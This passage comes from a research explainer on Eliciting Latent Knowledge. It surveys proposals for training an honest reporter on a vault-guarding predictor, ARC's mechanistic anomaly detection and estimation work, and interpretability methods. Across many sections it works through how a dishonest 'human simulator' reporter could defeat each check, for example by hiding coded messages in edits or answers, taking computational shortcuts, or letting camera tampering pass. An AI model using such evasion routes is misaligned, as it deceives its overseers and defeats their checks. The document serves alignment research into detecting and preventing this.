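Two controls would make the result easier to trust. In one, the text states outright that the guard catches the thief. The swap should then leave the answer at "yes". If the answer changes, the swap is destroying stored conclusions as well as the premise. The other control runs the experiment in reverse, from west to east, to detect a model that answers "yes" to everything.

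Even if the model answers "no" after the swap, it may have stored a "yes" and not used it. Researchers could check by running a probe on the activations from before the question and comparing its results with those of the same probe given only the thief's exit and the timetable. The swap itself is difficult because the model may have copied the exit into its activations for many later words. Shi's results are encouraging, since replacing the activations at a single place was often enough to change the answer.

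The same test would work on a video predictor. Researchers would record its activations, swap the thief's route, and then run the reporter. If the reporter's answer changes with the route, the reporter is doing the last step itself.

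## Training methods meant to make honest reporting the cheaper option

A plain speed penalty selects whichever reporter uses less computation. For a large predictor, that may be the human simulator. Researchers have therefore looked for other things to penalize in the reporter and, more recently, for methods that don't need a stored answer or that change the predictor itself.

### Charging for variables computed late

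The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. An honest reporter shouldn't need it, because the facts about the diamond come earlier, but a human simulator has to know what people will see. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest charging the reporter for how far into the predictor's computation it reads:

total loss = error on the training questions + λ × (predictor's computation up to the activations used + reporter's own computation)

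Without the last term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all of its work for free.

Suppose the predictor works forward in time and does one unit of computation for each second of a 1,000-second video. A thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at second 300, and the screen rips at second 900. The honest reporter can answer after 300 units. The simulator needs 900, because whether the owner will find out can't be determined before then.

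The counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. If the robber rigs the camera at second 200 and steals the diamond at second 300, it is clear what the owner will believe 100 seconds before it is clear what really happened. A reporter can then save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is.

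Training will favor this shortcut if it helps on any of the training questions, even if those cases are all harmless. For example, a technician might freeze the camera picture at second 200 and work near the diamond for a while without touching it. The shortcut reporter gives the correct answer, "safe", at second 200, while the honest one uses more computation to follow the technician to the door.

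This penalty works when the answer is spread across the network, as long as the predictor computes what is true before it computes what people will believe. The closest thing to a test on real networks is Mallen and colleagues' rule of probing their quirky models at an early layer, which helped. But they didn't train a reporter under the penalty, and their tasks included nothing like the robber.

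### Limits on what the reporter may read

Several entrants in the ELK contest proposed limiting how many activations the reporter can use. A small set fixed for each question works only if the answer is stored in one place, or at least within a known neighborhood, so this approach fails when the predictor keeps a list of claims. If the reporter can instead choose what to read next, the robber counterexample applies again.

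One variation penalizes the reporter if a second model, the reconstructor, can predict the video from the same activations the reporter receives. This should put a simulator at a disadvantage, because it needs information about what the video shows. But the Alignment Research Center objects that some activations may determine what people will believe and still lead to a lower penalty than the ones that determine the truth. For instance, the claim "no viewer will notice anything odd" reveals very few of the video's pixels.

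Another option is to train many reporters, each on a random selection of activations, and hope that some receive the activations needed for translation but not those needed for simulation. ARC thinks having even one direct translator in the collection would provide most of the benefit.

Suppose each reporter receives each activation with probability 0.9, translation needs 50 particular activations, and simulation needs five others. About 0.5 percent of the reporters (0.9⁵⁰) can translate, and 41 percent of those (1 − 0.9⁵) can't simulate. Out of 100,000 reporters, about 210 can translate but not simulate, so they can only report honestly.

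In ARC's counterexample, simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, so almost every selection that allows translation may allow simulation too. The method still works in the example above, where simulation needs a tenth as many. The counterexample becomes much stronger if the information is also redundant. If any of ten separate groups of five activations is enough for simulation, all ten groups are incomplete only 0.013 percent of the time, and the expected number of purely honest reporters drops from 210 to 0.07. Such redundancy seems likely because a predicted video repeats the same information across many pixels.

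Compression avoids the need to pick activations. A separate model reads the predictor's whole state, so the answers can be spread across it. The model then writes a short summary that is good enough to answer many questions but doesn't let a reconstructor recover the video. However, the shortest summary may come from simulating a human, working out which worlds that person would consider possible, and encoding only those. This can be shorter than an honest summary because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people. ARC isn't sure anyone could compute such a summary, since the obvious method lists every possible world. It expects the best practical compressor to translate the predictor's knowledge in some places and imitate a human in others.

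ARC judged the contest entries by looking for counterexamples like these rather than by running experiments, so an entry could fail on a predictor no one has ever seen. That is a reasonable standard for a worst-case method, but the results are weak evidence of how an entry would perform on today's networks.

### Changing one answer and checking what follows

Demski's contest entry uses the reporter to edit the predictor. A person takes an ordinary case in which the diamond is safe and asks what would have happened if it had been stolen. A search then finds the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter answer "stolen", and the predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed activations. The reporter answers more questions about the new state, and the person judges whether its answers are plausible.

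With an honest reporter, the smallest change might move the diamond. The predictor then predicts the consequences, such as an empty pedestal and an alarmed guard. With a simulator, the smallest change might alter the predicted picture. Nothing else in the predictor depends on that picture, so the guard walks past an empty pedestal without reacting, and the person can see that something is wrong.

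This requires local answers, meaning each one depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. If the relevant activations are in different places for every input, it isn't clear how to make the edit or what should count as the smallest one.

A non-local reporter can also cheat while giving perfectly consistent answers. It might simulate a human by default but treat some fixed group of activations as a signal. When someone alters those activations, the reporter decodes the change as a message, such as "pretend the diamond was stolen", and simulates a human answering questions about that hypothetical case.

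The search will select this fake edit because it is smaller. Suppose the diamond fills 1,000 positions in the predictor's grid. Moving it changes 2,000 entries, while a coded message might change only ten. Adding random noise could erase a message that short, but the reporter could repeat it 50 times and still change only 500 entries, a quarter as many as an honest edit. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on language models failed in a related way because the edits produced the right outputs by doing the computation themselves.

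### Methods that depend on reusing work

Some proposals rely only on honesty saving work, so it doesn't matter where the predictor keeps an answer. One gives the predictor a helper that is very good at inference in the human's model of the world. The reporter translates the predictor's intermediate state into human terms, the helper works out what follows, and the reporter translates the result back for the predictor to use. An honest reporter could pass some of the work to the helper, but a simulator would gain nothing because it has to do the human inference itself before it can report anything.

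But the predictor benefits from any useful computation, whether or not the report is true. The Alignment Research Center imagines a reporter that describes a computer in the corner of the room running exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and says that the computer's output is important to what happens next. The helper then spends its time on that calculation, and its picture of the world has almost nothing to do with the vault.

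A similar problem affects proposals that reward the reporter when its answers help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. When people can't check the answers, the reporter can use them to send a coded message instead of the truth. If the true answer to each of 100 such questions is "yes" with probability 0.9, independently of the others, honest answers carry about 47 bits of information, while arbitrary answers can carry 100. Requiring the answers to be consistent with one another makes a code much harder to construct, but the observations and the other answers still won't determine some facts, which may include whether someone has tampered with the camera.

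Christiano and colleagues think consistency checks could also strengthen a speed penalty. A simulator normally handles each case separately, so it might report tampering in one video and none in a nearly identical one where the signs are hidden. If trainers compare answers across many randomly chosen cases, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across all of them, which might take more computation than telling the truth. But the checks depend on what people can notice, so the computation needed to satisfy them may not grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this objection "very far from watertight", which makes the combination one of the more promising ideas in their report.

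The last proposal of this kind trains a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the one before, with a reporter for each. Training penalizes the difference between one reporter and the next instead of the final reporter's size. The first predictor is simple enough that honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. At each later step, a small update should be enough to keep the reporter honest.

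Suppose each update adds 10 bits to the translator's description, and replacing it with a simulator would add 200. After 50 updates, the translator's description has grown by 500 bits, so training from scratch might have produced the simulator instead. But at each step in the series, keeping the translator adds only 10 bits while replacing it would add 200, so the translator stays. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because dishonesty would require a bigger change.

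The argument fails when the predictor acquires a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that tracks individual cells might begin to track gliders too, and average the two forecasts with a weight of 1 percent on the new one. The honest reporter then needs a complete translator for gliders, even though they barely affect the forecast yet. If that translator takes 1,000 bits and a simulator that imitates people on the new part takes 200, training adds the simulator. The reporter is then honest about what the predictor represents through cells but imitates people on everything it represents through gliders.

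One reply is that a predictor with both methods may need to convert between them, for instance to model a collision between two gliders in more detail. The reporter could then reuse that conversion. ARC agrees this is possible but says the predictor might perform better if it used the same capacity to improve the new method until it replaced the old one.

### Looking for the reason instead of the answer

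In 2022 the Alignment Research Center turned to a different approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which proposes to find out why the diamond normally appears on camera, then check whether a new prediction has the same cause.

The method starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. An automated search looks for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce that picture. In a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies. This is true even if the fake is a perfect copy, because the original atoms didn't stay in place.

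In general terms, let f(x) be some property of the predictor's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a picture of a diamond. For a new input x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − average of f on the trusted cases

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary among the trusted cases.

This removes the need for a localized answer. The explanation can involve any number of activations, and nobody has to define "diamond" in the predictor's terms. The method might even help with some answers the predictor never computes. When a thief replays an old recording, for example, the predictor may never compute whether the thief escapes, but the picture now comes from the recording instead of the diamond. A successful test would flag the plan for that reason, though the owner still wouldn't learn what happens to the diamond.

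The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example. Scientists see only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 percent. The cause is gliders, which the scientists have never seen. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

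The predictor fills a grid with random live cells and runs the rules. An explanation that treats every cell as independent predicts no link between the sensors. A better one adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and that often nothing gets in the glider's way. This gives a rate of 0.004 percent, 40 times the independent rate but still less than half the real one. To test a new case, a program checks whether the five cells appeared and nothing got in the glider's way. This check doesn't require a variable for "glider", and the scientists don't have to know what a glider looks like.

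The test needs care when several things can cause the pattern. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the link between the sensors, and a configuration called an acorn accounts for the rest. A test based on an explanation that includes both would not flag acorns. ARC instead proposes searching for any explanation that covers nearly all of the link in the trusted cases but doesn't cover the new case. Such an explanation can leave out acorns, so the search flags every acorn.

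Taken literally, this rule would flag every new case, because any new case has some feature that was rare in training, and an explanation restricted to cases without that feature would still cover nearly all the trusted data. ARC hopes to prevent this by starting from one explanation and allowing the search only to remove parts of it.

Real gliders can also set off the test if a machine in the grid produces them, because the explanation assumes they appeared by chance. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would be the glider rather than whatever made it, but isn't sure this will work. It concedes that a detector that flags anything unusual "would not constitute a solution to ELK".

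### Matolcsi's objections and a reply from ARC

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, expects false alarms to be a serious problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and an AI that shoots them down with its own. The diamond is still in the vault, but nothing like this happened in any trusted case. He doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would cover this defense and still exclude tampering. Others at ARC agreed that cases like this would cause false alarms, but expected such cases to be rarer than he did.

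ARC's proposed solution looks for tampering by deleting some of a plan's actions and checking whether the cameras still match. If a plan fakes the pictures from two cameras, deleting one of the faking actions leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Deleting parts of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but both cameras will still show the same thing. A plan with 30 actions has over a billion subsets, but there's no need to try them all, because if a separate action fakes each camera, a random half of the plan will contain exactly one of those two actions about half the time.

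Matolcsi likes the idea but points out cases it misses. An AI could hire people to tamper with both cameras, which makes the tampering a single action. The method can also raise false alarms. If a robber attacks the cameras and an honest AI defends them, deleting half of the AI's actions means it protects only some cameras, and the pictures don't match. ARC had no solution to this.

Finding the explanations may be harder still. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards good explanations might derive Newton's law of gravity, which the model never used. This is the problem of uncomputed answers again, and an explanation covering all such answers could take much more computation than training the model did.

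Some facts also have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. But if the search can accept that without further explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and then we would learn nothing about deception from the explanation.

A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely computational, and accepts brute facts only about the data. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact about text. The model's good behavior is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that prefers simple facts wouldn't accept it. The reply describes a family of estimates

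G_m(X | π)

where X is the quantity someone wants to know, π is the explanation and m is the computation available. There would be one π for the whole network, about as large as the network and learned alongside it. Unimportant details wouldn't have to be in π, because the estimator could work them out when someone asked, at the price of a larger m.

This handles the apples and the Moon better than the earlier plan because nobody has to derive gravity in advance. It also makes everything depend on finding π, and the researcher accepts that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious.

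### Estimates without running the network

ARC's recent results concern the simpler task of predicting a network's average behavior from its weights. The standard method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. ARC conjectures that a "mechanistic" estimate, which does not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones, can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

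Estimating the probability of rare events matters for safety because a model may misbehave so rarely that no test catches it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, reports early results in which ARC's methods beat plain sampling. But Matolcsi reports in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that the method based on ARC's own ideas did worse than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the oversampling.

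The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a clearer success, on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Starting from the distribution of the inputs, the method calculates the distribution of the activations one layer at a time, without running the network. For example, if the input to a rectified-linear unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method also tracks how the distributions in later layers depart from a bell curve.

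For a network of width n and an error of about ε, the computation grows as

sampling: n² / ε²

ARC's best method: n / ε²

Sampling a network of width 256 takes 65,536 runs to reach an error of 1/256. In experiments with four hidden layers of that width, ARC's best methods beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations. They could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error of under 30 percent. But they often took longer to run, because ARC hadn't optimized them for the hardware.

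This is progress on estimation, but a network with random weights contains no knowledge to elicit. The method also relies on the weights being random, which they no longer are after training. For trained networks, ARC plans to watch the training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and give it to the estimator as advice. Watching may be necessary because, as most cryptographers believe, a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can extract more from the finished code than its inputs and outputs.

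The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view, says ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. Anomaly detection is listed as optional and mostly set aside for now, and the author can't say how it would work. So the part of the plan that would replace the honest reporter is the least developed.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director estimates a chance of about 10 percent that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach fails, the director thinks there is a significant chance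 that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

### Building a predictor that is easier to read

A developer could instead train the predictor to keep its computation in fewer places. Researchers have tested two methods for doing this on small, real language models.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed as much of each model as they could without hurting its performance on a simple task, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string in Python code. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained of ordinary models with a similar training loss, and people could often follow it step by step.

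Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, far more than the ELK report's formal problem statement allows. The researchers also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. However, larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and readability, and the researchers had some early success using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

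Sparse weights don't guarantee a localized answer either. If each neuron has only ten inputs, combining a million grid positions would take six layers, and training wouldn't favor building those layers if the predictions don't depend on the total.

Gradient routing lets developers choose where a network learns something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each weight's update by a mask that depends on the training example:

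new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask(example) × gradient

If a weight's mask is 0 for a training example, that example does not change the weight. In one experiment, a network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits learned to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other. Researchers could later remove a subject localized this way by deleting part of the network, though this reduced general performance somewhat. The largest language model they tested had about 0.7 billion parameters.

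The result that matters most for ELK is that the method worked with only some of the relevant data labeled. Once a region of the network had begun to specialize in a subject, it also picked up related material from unlabeled examples. For the SmartVault, developers could route videos of obvious thefts to a few chosen neurons and hope that the predictor uses the same neurons for thefts that people can't detect. If it does, the reporter could read from those neurons, but only for thefts that the predictor represents.
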